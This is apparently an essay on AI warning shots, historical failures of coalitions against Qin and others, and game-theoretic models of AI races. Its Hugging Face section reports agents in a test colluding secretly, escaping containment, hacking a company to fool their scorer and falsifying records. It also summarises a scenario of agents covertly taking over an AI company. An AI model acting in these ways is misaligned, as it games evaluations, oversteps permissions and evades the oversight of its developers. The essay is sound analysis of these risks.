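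Cyberattacks on essential services are the most likely of the three, and it is often easier to tell that AI took part. Their effect on the public depends on whether they disrupt everyday life. A 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, led to shortages and panic buying, even though the attackers never reached the pipeline's controls. A more technically sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it. Experts have predicted AI-assisted attacks for years, so another attack may not surprise anyone. The obvious response is to use AI for defence, and if the attacker is a hostile state, the public will be angry with that state.

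Suppose, purely for illustration, that an incident had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, independently of the rest. Its chance of meeting all eight would be about 17 per cent. With five such incidents, the chance that at least one would meet all eight rises to about 60 per cent. The chance of a successful warning therefore depends heavily on how many warning shots there will be, and on whether each failure makes the next less likely to succeed. False alarms made people less vigilant before Pearl Harbor, and AI incidents that people dismiss could do the same.

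### The case for expecting useful warnings

Early writers on AI takeover often assumed that a single system would behave well until it could win, and so give no warning. Several features of AI development make this less likely. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model with unintended goals might expect to lose its chance if it waits, and might act before it can succeed. The abilities of current systems are also uneven, so a model may be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether anyone will notice. And if progress slows for a while, there is more time for things to go wrong on a small scale first.

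Such failures would be useful even if the public ignored them. Air accident investigators learn things from a wreck that no one had foreseen, and AI engineers could likewise study a real failure, reproduce it under controlled conditions and look for ways to prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares are sceptical of this comparison. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers were able to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe because they understood every component. AI developers who find bad behaviour mostly retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. This is a strong objection to relying on accidents to make AI safe, but a weaker one to warning shots, because a government can restrict a system without knowing why it misbehaved.

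Governments seldom regulate a danger that nobody has yet seen, so it is politically easier for them to act on a real incident than on a forecast. People could read an ambiguous incident as evidence of the danger or dismiss it, so preparation might make a large difference. Advocates could draft policies beforehand, decide what sort of event would justify each one, and explain the danger to the public so that people recognise an example when they see it. Without that preparation, people may overlook the real cause. If an AI system killed patients in several hospitals, for instance, early reports might attribute the deaths to a power cut in one and a faulty update in another, and most people would have stopped paying attention by the time investigators found the real cause.

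People who have prepared a policy to propose after an incident have a reason to exaggerate the next weak warning sign, and each exaggeration makes the public less willing to listen. Some campaigners also object to any strategy that treats a disaster as an opportunity, because their goal is to prevent disasters.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents taking the test were supposed to work separately, without access to the open internet. Instead they communicated with one another, got out of the test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack on their own.

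There had been earlier signs. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, reports that agents had been communicating without permission since May. During an investigation that began on 5 July, OpenAI's security staff cleared the agents' message board without knowing it existed. Within days the agents had set up another. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concludes that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The staff had the evidence on their own computers but did not see what it meant, much as Israeli analysts in 1973 could see Egyptian troops beside the canal but misread their purpose.

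OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

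Early press reports, such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, described it as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Many had tasks that a fault in the test made impossible to do as instructed, and had begun looking for ways to cheat. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got each answer, and most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some recognised that the attack lay outside their task and took part anyway, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They also tried to falsify records of their own actions. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

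The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI tools, which were often unreliable, for much of the reading. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or what the agents did after 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### One incident, several readings

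OpenAI called the incident a warning shot for the company and the world. It listed the problems as cheating on tests, persisting at impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and picking up goals from other agents. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought the company's first announcement was mainly meant to publicise how capable its models were. The two views are compatible, since a company can describe a real danger in a way that also promotes its product.

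Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was more alarmed than OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) says the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She imagines agents that secretly establish themselves inside an AI company, draw in each new model, and gain control as the company hands them more of its work. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within about six months. This is a personal forecast, and the later steps are even more speculative. She also calls the incident perhaps the last clear warning, for a reason that is easier to assess. The July agents were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people, and agents that did try to hide would be harder to catch.

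Sceptics accepted that the incident had happened. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's (2026) *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, said that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated to complete its task. He said this in July, before the investigators had published anything, and their findings largely support his account of the motive. The findings are less reassuring about the danger, because the usual argument that developers could lose control of AI does not depend on rebellion, only on a system pursuing some goal by means its developers did not want, as this one did. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, blamed the people who designed the experiment and kept it running. They surely could have prevented the incident, as he says, but the next company may make similar mistakes with a more capable model.

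The first reaction in Washington was cautious. Revell (2026) reported on 23 July, in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, that the White House was monitoring the incident. The following week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a quick release of the company's latest model, which had taken part in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Axios treated the incident mainly as a warning to those who defend hospitals, banks and utilities against hackers.

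Measured against the eight conditions, the incident did well on some and badly on others.

| Condition | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Likely | Met: it happened |
| Timely | Unknown, because nobody knows when the response window closes |
| Visceral | Weak: no reported deaths and no disruption to daily life |
| Sudden | Mostly met: the public learned of it within days, though the behaviour began in May |
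| Unexpected | Met for many, including one of the investigators |
| Attributed to AI | Met, although some blamed OpenAI's staff instead |
| Causing backlash | Mixed: calls for regulation, but also for better cyber defence |
| Response available | Partly met: legislators had proposals to take up |

The hack surprised some observers more than others. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on AI policy, argues that little about it was new, and that the interesting question is why it got attention when earlier incidents had not. If so, the details of an event may matter less than whether people are ready to notice it, as Grace's reply to Yudkowsky would suggest. Theo Bearman, an AI policy researcher quoted in Common Dreams, called the hack a "quintessential warning shot". Platformer wrote that few people seemed ready to accept what it implied.

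The incident counts against the view that dangerous systems would give no sign before they could take over. These agents acted together on a large scale, against their developer's wishes, and people found out in time to stop them and study the records. It also supports much of what Gwern predicted, because informed people variously interpreted the same facts as a step towards takeover, a badly run test or a marketing exercise. Most agreed that something should change, but they disagreed about whether it should be OpenAI's procedures, everyone's cyber defences or the pace of AI development, and only slowing development would count as restraint.

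## Why threatened states fail to combine against a common danger

People who believe a warning may still leave it to others to respond. If several states could stop an invader together, all would benefit from the victory, but only those that fought would lose soldiers and spend money. Each therefore has a reason to let the others fight. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem, and many people see one in the race between AI developers too.

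Threatened states can avoid joining a coalition in several ways. The political scientist Victoria Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), notes that they can declare themselves neutral or buck-pass (rely on others to resist). They can also make concessions to the stronger power, submit to it, or bandwagon (join the stronger side for a share of the gains). Every state that gives in or stands aside leaves the expanding power relatively stronger, so the next state has less chance of resisting successfully.

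In an influential 1979 theory, Kenneth Waltz argued that states will balance if they want to survive and have no government above them. Balancing means arming or forming alliances to stop a power that seeks to dominate. If Waltz was right, an accurate warning of conquest should normally be enough to produce a common defence.

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) describes two further obstacles. First, the danger is greater for some states than for others. Distant states can wait for nearer ones to fight, while the nearest may prefer mild subjection to the risk of destruction. Second, several powers may be growing at once. States may then disagree about which is the main threat, and stopping one may help another grow.

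### Six states and one invader

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an invader threatens six equally strong states and that any four of them could stop it together. Each state values its independence at 10 and loses 2 by joining the alliance, whether the alliance wins or not. If the alliance wins, it also imposes a loss of 3 on any state that stayed out, perhaps by closing its markets to that state's merchants.

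| Number of other states that join | Result for a state that joins | Result for a state that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None, one or two | −2 | 0 |
| Three | 8 | 0 |
| Four or five | 8 | 7 |

A state that joins alone loses 2 and the invader conquers it anyway, so it does better to stay out. If the other five all join, a state that stays out gets 7 instead of 8, so it does better to join. "All join" and "none join" are therefore both stable, because no state can do better by changing only its own choice. All six would much prefer "all join", but they cannot get there from "none join" by switching one at a time, because four of them would have to switch together.

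Suppose a state must decide without knowing what the other five will do, but expects them either all to join, with probability *p*, or all to stay out. Joining is then worth 10*p* − 2 on average and staying out is worth 7*p*, so joining is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If every state put the chance at 60 per cent, none would join, even though all six believed the warning and each would have joined if it were sure the others would.

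Without the payment of 3, a state that stayed out while the others won would keep the full 10, so a fifth or sixth member would rather leave. An alliance of exactly four would still be stable, since each member would know that its departure meant defeat. But there are 15 ways to choose four states out of six, and every state would like to be one of the two left out, so they might not agree on who should join before the invader arrived.

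The invader can also offer a separate peace. Suppose it secretly promises three members of a full alliance a settlement worth 9 each if they leave. Each of the three thinks the other five will keep fighting, and prefers 9 to 8. If all three accept, only three members remain, the alliance loses, and the invader no longer needs to keep its promises.

### How Qin conquered its six rivals

China's Warring States period (453 to 221 BC) is named after the seven major states that fought over the country. Qin lay in the west, Qi in the east, Chu in the south and Yan in the north, with Han, Wei and Zhao between them. *A Quantitative Study of Alliance Structures in the Warring States* (Hu, 2015) reconstructs their alliances year by year, mainly from a chronology by the ancient historian Sima Qian. The most common pattern was no alliance, with 146 observations over 233 years. Many of those years came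 before anyone had reason to fear Qin, so the figure is better evidence of how rarely these states allied than of how they responded to danger.

Qin was weak at first, and lost territory to Wei between 419 and 385 BC. Its rulers began reforms in 356 BC. They replaced nobles with officials chosen for their ability, and extended the administration down to individual households. They gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything people produced above subsistence, and made military service universal. Soldiers could earn land and honours by winning, and faced torture or death for deserting. Other states had tried similar measures, but Qin applied them more thoroughly. Qin also said that it only wanted to regain its place among the great powers, which was easy to believe because it had recently been losing wars. Hui calculates that Qin started 7 per cent of the wars involving great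 powers in the three centuries before the reforms, and 54 per cent afterwards.

By the 320s BC, strategists in the other states were recommending that the weak ally against Qin, a policy known as *hezong*. Qin responded with *lianheng*, which meant dividing its opponents and dealing with them separately. The diplomat Zhang Yi assured Qin's king that *hezong* was impractical because even brothers fight over money. The record largely supports him. After 356 BC Qin started 51 wars against its rivals, and Hui finds that they responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The other three beat Qin, but not decisively enough to stop its rise.

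Some of the deals that divided Qin's rivals resemble the separate peace in the six-state example. In 312 BC the two strongest states, Chu and Qi, were allies. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to break with Qi. Chu did so, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. Chu's king was furious and attacked Qin twice. Qi did not help, and Chu lost both times. By the end of the war Chu had lost 600 *li* of its own land.

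In 279 BC Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could invade Chu again without Zhao attacking from behind. Zhao agreed, and Qin took the western half of Chu. Seventeen years later Qin attacked Zhao. Zhao's armies held out for two years, until Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to have the commander dismissed. Qin then crushed Zhao's forces in 260 BC.

Bribery also ended the most promising of the late alliances. In 247 BC several states put their armies under a single general from Wei, who drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin paid officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

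The six states fought one another even without Qin's encouragement. More than a quarter of the wars involving great powers after 356 BC included attacks by the six on one another. Qi Haixia points out in *Balancing in Ancient China* that a state that had ceded land to Qin often tried to make up the loss by taking land from another state. Other states also attacked those that Qin had weakened. Yan attacked Zhao in 251 BC, after Zhao had lost a war against Qin and barely survived a siege of its capital.

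By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory of the seven states, and Hui judges that the other six together could no longer match it. But she also thinks the outcome may have remained open until 247 BC, because that year's alliance won its campaign. If so, a lasting alliance would probably have stopped Qin in 279 BC, so the six states' failure to form one was a coordination failure. After 247 BC even a united defence would probably have lost, so by then the six also lacked the capacity to stop Qin.

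Li Si, one of Qin's strategists, urged the king to finish the conquest quickly because the other states might recover and form another alliance if he waited. Qin began its final campaigns in 236 BC and spent heavily on bribes to keep its opponents apart. The other states mobilised women and teenagers as well as men, but each fought alone. Han fell in 230 BC, followed by Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and, in 221 BC, Qi.

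### Why coalitions had stopped Wei and Qi

The same states had stopped earlier bids for domination. When Wei attacked Zhao and later Han, coalitions led by Qi defeated it in 353 and 342 BC. Qi then became the strongest state and began to expand. In 284 BC five states, including Qin, combined against Qi and nearly destroyed it. So Qin's rivals knew how to form an effective coalition and had done so within living memory.

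Qi Haixia attributes the difference to how much each power's conduct alarmed the others. States of the time accepted that a victor might take cities from a major state or annex a medium-sized one, but not that it might annex a major state outright. Wei and Qi broke this rule and provoked a fierce response. Qin mostly took land piece by piece until it was too strong to stop. It also befriended distant states while attacking its neighbours, so the distant states felt less threatened.

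A plausible mechanism for this is that when an invader breaks a rule everyone recognises, each state learns that the others have seen it too and are likely to respond. In the six-state example, that would raise each state's estimate of the chance that the rest will join. A series of small conquests gives no such signal, because it isn't clear which lost city should bring everyone to war.

Qi Haixia's list of 11 coalitions gives this explanation only partial support.

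| Target of the coalition | Had the target violently annexed a large state? | Coalitions | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Qi | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Qin | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Qin | No | 6 | 3 |

Coalitions always succeeded against Wei and Qi, but succeeded against Qin half the time, whether or not it had broken the rule. (Qi Haixia counts four successes against Qin, one more than Hui does.) There are too few cases to settle the matter. "Success" also covers very different results, since the coalition of 284 BC crippled Qi while the victories over Qin only pushed it back for a time.

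The lack of a strong leader may have mattered more. Qi was the state most likely to organise a defence against Qin. It had led the coalitions against Wei, but the other states helped to destroy its power, and after 284 BC it was too weak to lead again. It turned to strict neutrality and stayed out of the last three coalitions against Qin. Qi Haixia compares Qi's position to Britain's in the wars against Napoleon, as a rich, powerful state at the edge of the region whose persistence could have held an alliance together.

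Qi Haixia also argues that the six states misjudged Qin's ambition, which would make this partly a perception failure. That is convincing for the early decades, when Wei and then Qi looked more dangerous, but less so after 284 BC, when Hui considers Qin the unmistakable threat. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through the last decades of the period, understood the danger. He wrote that states that sided with Qin would lose their land bit by bit, while those that joined the alliance would exhaust themselves rescuing weak neighbours. He had stopped believing that an alliance could work, so a more accurate warning about Qin would not have changed his mind.

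### Miantonomi's appeal to the Montauketts

In the early 1640s Miantonomi, a sachem (chief) of the Narragansetts in southern New England, crossed to Long Island to ask the Montauketts for help against the English. According to *So Must We Be One..., Otherwise We Shall Be All Gone Shortly*, the fullest account comes from Lion Gardener, an English military engineer who lived nearby and wrote it in 1660.

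According to Gardener, Miantonomi first told the Montaukett sachem, Wyandanch, to stop giving the English wampum, the shell beads that served as tribute. Wyandanch feared that the English would then kill his people, as they had killed the Pequots in 1637. Miantonomi replied that paying tribute had not saved the Pequots. Wyandanch consulted Gardener, who advised him to delay his answer for a month and wrote to the leaders of Connecticut. They forbade Wyandanch to give the Narragansetts anything.

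Miantonomi later returned with a troop of men while Wyandanch was away. He said that the Indians must unite as the English had, "otherwise we shall be all gone shortly". Their fathers had plenty of deer, fish and fowl, he said, but the English had taken the land, and English cattle were eating the grass and English pigs were ruining the clam beds, so everyone would soon starve.

He planned for all the Indians of the region to attack on a single day. He said that sachems from east to west had agreed, and that the Mohawks had joined. He would send men to Block Island and on to Long Island, where they would fight alongside 200 local men. The signal would be three fires on a clear night forty days later. The attackers were to kill men, women and children, but spare the cows, which would provide food until the deer recovered.

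The Montauketts' elders approved the plan and kept it from Wyandanch when he came home, but he suspected something and went to Gardener, who told him how to find out the rest. Gardener then sent the details to the English authorities, but his boat was away, so the letter took 15 days to arrive. When the elders realised that Wyandanch had told Gardener, they sent a canoe to warn the Narragansetts, and the attack never took place.

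Gardener's account of Miantonomi's speech is hostile and third-hand. He had bought his island from Wyandanch and counted him as a friend. When he wrote the account, he was urging the colonial governors to take the Narragansetts more seriously and complaining that they ignored him. Neither he nor Wyandanch heard the speech, and he recorded it nearly two decades later. He puts Miantonomi's fall in the following spring, whereas Native Northeast Portal's *Miantonomo* places his capture in August 1643. The English had already accused Miantonomi of organising a conspiracy in 1640, but he persuaded them then that the charge was a plot by Uncas, the leader of the rival Mohegans.

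If the account is broadly right, Miantonomi correctly forecast the general course of events, since the colonists went on to take most of the region's land. But Wyandanch had good reasons to refuse him. The Narragansetts were used to collecting presents from the Montauketts, and Wyandanch told Gardener that they meant to destroy him and Uncas before turning on the English. They were therefore also a threat to Wyandanch, and a more familiar one than the English. Miantonomi also had a poor record as an ally against the English, having contributed nearly 500 warriors to their 1637 expedition against the Pequots.

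A surprise attack is also harder to organise than an open alliance, because a single informer can ruin it. If ten groups each have an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all ten keep it is about 35 per cent. To recruit allies, Miantonomi had to tell many people his plan, and any of them could reveal it. Some later leaders, including Pontiac and Tecumseh, did get warriors from many nations to fight together.

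Calling this a coordination failure requires a guess about whether Miantonomi's attack would have worked, which nobody can know. The rivalry between the Mohegans and the Narragansetts outlasted the plan. Uncas captured Miantonomi in battle, and the commissioners of the United Colonies, a joint body of the English colonies, condemned him to death. They handed him back to Uncas, whose brother killed him.

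### How often states balance

The Qin and Narragansett cases could be exceptions. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) used eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years to test whether states generally combine against a dominant power. It found no general tendency towards balance.

Kaufman and colleagues describe the cases at greater length in a companion book. The cases include Assyria's conquests in the Middle East, the Greek cities' struggle with Persia, the rise of Rome, the states of ancient India, and China under Qin. Scholars had developed balance-of-power theory from modern European history, so the researchers looked elsewhere. They asked whether several powers of similar strength survived, and whether states allied, armed or copied the strongest power's methods. The second question matters because states might try to balance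 and still lose, in which case the theory would be wrong about the outcome but right about how states behave. In most of the cases, one power came to dominate.

Eight cases can refute the idea that balancing always works, but they can't show how often it does. The researchers chose the cases, and their selection may be skewed toward successful empires, which tend to leave more records than failed bids for empire. The cases also don't independently support Hui's account of Qin, because she was on the team and wrote the chapter on China.

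*The End of Balance-of-Power Theory* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2009) is a reply to the original article. Later scholars associate Eilstrup-Sangiovanni with the view that the last few centuries provide enough evidence to understand the balance of power. On that view, the fate of ancient kingdoms does not count against a theory of modern states. But Waltz wrote that hegemony (dominance by one state) had led to balance through all the centuries we can contemplate. Limiting the theory to modern times abandons that claim and leaves open what made modern states better at combining. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and concluded that a weak version of the theory might survive, but that balance is not the natural condition of international politics.

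Napoleon's defeat is one of the best examples for the theory, and it suggests some conditions that help states combine. France had transformed its army and government so suddenly that nobody could mistake the threat. It also depended for soldiers on allies that could change sides, as several did. Hui notes that allies supplied half of the 600,000 men with whom Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812, while Qin had raised an army of the same size for its final war against Chu entirely from its own population.

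Britain, meanwhile, paid other states to fight. In the six-state example, a subsidy that halved the cost of joining would lower the confidence each state needs in the others from two-thirds to one-third. Even with British money, Napoleon's enemies had to try repeatedly, and Qi Haixia counts six coalitions against him. They could keep trying partly because Napoleon wanted defeated states as allies and so left them able to rebuild their armies. Qin did not want such allies, and it killed so many defeated soldiers that its rivals could not easily recover.

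## Why a shared danger may not stop an AI race

Qin threatened six other states and stood to gain by conquering them, but an AI system outside anyone's control would threaten the country that built it as much as that country's rivals. This shared danger seems likely to make restraint easier, since no country profits from a disaster that it also suffers. Several mathematical models of an AI race differ on whether it does, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what a country can achieve by holding back.

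### An early model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. The teams' "enmity" towards one another runs from 0, if they don't mind who wins, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

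Suppose two teams are fully hostile (an enmity of 1) and each has a capability somewhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each does best to choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The risk rises to 80 per cent with five such teams, and falls to zero with two teams whose enmity is 0.5. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from a half to two-thirds, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay in front.

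Enmity measures how bad losing the race is compared with a disaster, so a worse disaster lowers enmity and makes teams more careful. If the disaster became twice as bad, the enmity between the two teams would fall from 1 to 0.5 and they would take every precaution. In this model, a greater danger does restrain the race, because each team chooses how much risk to take and suffers the consequences if it wins.

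### How the danger cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model two countries are competing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Five quantities determine what each can expect:

- *V* is the value of AGI that works as intended.
- *π* is the chance that it does work as intended.
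- *S* is the share of that value that goes to the follower.
- *D* is the cost of a disaster to each country.
- *I* is what the leader spends to deploy.

On average the leader gets (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower gets SπV − (1 − π)D. Both lose (1 − π)D because a disaster harms both countries no matter which one caused it. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's cancels this term and leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I. As long as the follower's share, *S*, is below a half, a country would rather lead than follow whenever *V* is above I/((1 − 2S)π). Tan calls this value the preemption threshold, and it doesn't depend on how bad the disaster would be.

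Suppose the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0, and let *π* be 0.5, *I* be 10 and *V* be 80. The preemption threshold is then 10/0.5, or 20, and AGI is worth four times that.

| Cost of disaster (*D*) | Leading pays | Following pays | Advantage of leading | Value of AGI at which leading breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | −10 | 30 | 40 |
| 100 | −20 | −50 | 30 | 120 |
| 1,000 | −470 | −500 | 30 | 1,020 |

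When *D* is 100, a country that deploys first expects to lose 20, but it deploys first anyway because it would expect to lose 50 by following. When *D* is 1,000, both outcomes are ruinous, but deploying first is still better by 30.

The last column gives what Tan calls the survival threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). If AGI is worth less than this but more than the preemption threshold, countries hurry to deploy it even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Its width is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, which is 100 when *D* is 100 and 1,000 when *D* is 1,000. (Tan's text subtracts the two in the wrong order, which would make the width negative, but the region does grow with *D*, as Tan concludes.)

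A larger disaster can even give countries more reason to hurry if each believes it is the more careful one. Suppose each puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4. Following is now worth −60 when *D* is 100 and −600 when *D* is 1,000, and the advantage of leading rises from 40 to 130. Tan calls the extra advantage the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in how the heads of several AI companies have justified building advanced AI, though at most one of them can be right that his company is the safest.

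Tan concludes that a warning shot would not slow the race by itself, because it only raises people's estimate of *D*. It would help if it led governments to change the payoffs. One of the two ways Tan suggests is to require the leader to put up collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The collateral would have to be twice *D* to make the leader wait as long as is best for the two countries together, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much if the danger is global ruin.

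Alternatively, the countries could agree to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need about 45 per cent of the value when *D* is 100, and 49.5 per cent when *D* is 1,000. The winner would also have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to. Qin was in that position when it broke its promise to Chu.

### What changes if both sides can wait

In Tan's model, a country that does not lead has to follow, which means its rival deploys. Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much this matters. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back can expect peace, which the model values at about 0, so the threshold for a first strike rises with the damage a war would do. If the winner takes everything, the formula for that threshold is identical to the one for the survival threshold in the AGI race, and the two cases differ only in what happens to a country that waits.

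Suppose both countries can wait, and each gets 0 if they both do. When *D* is 100, a country that deployed alone would get −20, so it has no reason to break an agreement to wait if it trusts its rival to keep it. When *D* is 20, it would get +20 by deploying alone, so it would break the agreement even if it were sure its rival would keep it. The size of the disaster therefore determines whether joint restraint can last, even though it didn't affect whether a country would rather lead or follow.

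The size of *D* also affects how much trust the countries need. Suppose that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first incurs *I*. When *D* is 100, a country does better to wait if it thinks there is more than a 43 per cent chance that its rival will wait too. When *D* is 1,000, a 3 per cent chance is enough. Tan's result is the special case in which a country sees no chance that its rival will wait. When *D* is below 60, a country gains by deploying alone, so no amount of trust is enough to make waiting the better choice.

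Persuading decision-makers that the danger is greater can therefore make joint restraint stable where it was not, and reduce the trust it requires. The saviour premium works against this. If each country again puts its rival's chance of success at 0.4, the premium raises the trust required from 43 to 50 per cent when *D* is 100, and from 3 to 12 per cent when *D* is 1,000.

Restraint also becomes harder with more rivals. When *D* is 100, a country with one rival should wait if it thinks that rival is 80 per cent likely to wait. With five such rivals, it should deploy, because the chance that all five will wait is only about 33 per cent.

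In a race that is an assurance game, each side would hold back if it trusted the others to do so, but not otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race even if it knew that the others had stopped. Failure in either game is a coordination failure if joint restraint would have worked. The remedy in an assurance game is to give the players a reason to trust one another, while a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties for racing or a smaller prize for winning.

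The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that, on fairly modest assumptions about the danger, the AI race is an assurance game. If doom would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of doom passes 10 per cent. If doom would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect these thresholds, though it does affect how much trust each side needs.

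People who think the danger is unlikely can accept this argument and still want to race. The sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12 per cent. If that were the risk from a race, doom would have to be more than 800 times as bad as winning would be good for racing to be a bad bet. One reader of the essay added that an individual leader might value winning very highly, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

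*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from premises that supporters of a race usually accept. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race increases the risks of war between great powers and of loss of control. Both risks make racing less attractive than an agreement.

### Two models of agreed restraint

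*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*. A careful country with an accelerating rival has a chance *x*, less than a half, of being first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a coordination game (here, the same as an assurance game) if it is less.

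For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's expected prize by 16. Accelerating is worth it if *c* is 10 but not if *c* is 30.

If the rival is already accelerating, the country bears *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels out just as *D* does in Tan's model. Tan says the results differ because the countries in this study choose before the race begins, whereas those in Tan's model are already racing. But countries can change their pace during a race, so it matters whether each could still tell that the other had slowed down.

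Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and both countries benefit from AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 10, so that accelerating is worth 6 more than going carefully when AGI arrives. Suppose also that a country gains 1 more per round from careful development until then, perhaps because it causes fewer accidents. The careful pace is stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 14 per cent. An agreement could therefore hold while AGI seemed distant and break down as it approached.

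In this model, one of the two countries will certainly build AGI, so they can agree only on how fast to go. A more recent RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation to stop AGI from spreading.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. Suppose two countries are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Their formulas then give three ranges:

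| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the benefit of winning safely | What each country does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races even if the other pauses |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Pauses if the other does |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses even if the other races |

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the first boundary falls from 1.6 to about 0.8.

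A race may also continue when one country is well ahead. The leader may be happy to pause, because it is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely. The other country may still race, because cutting corners is its only chance of catching up. In that case, the country that needs to be persuaded of the danger is the one behind, so persuading the leader does not help.

In the bottom row of the table, the country stops even though its rival doesn't, which seems to contradict Tan. It stops because, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses may still win, and its superintelligence is then certain to be safe, so pausing lowers everyone's risk. In Tan's basic model, the risk is the same whichever country deploys, so holding back protects nobody. Tan's assumption fits a race in which both sides use similar methods and will finish at about the same time, while Roussel and colleagues'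 assumption fits one in which precautions work well and barely slow development. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but it is optimistic to assume that a pause would remove all the risk.

Roussel and colleagues accept that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they expect it to grow because they think governments increasingly fear loss of control. Their evidence includes a 2023 letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, a declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government thinks it would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning the race. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.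 Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter and later called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

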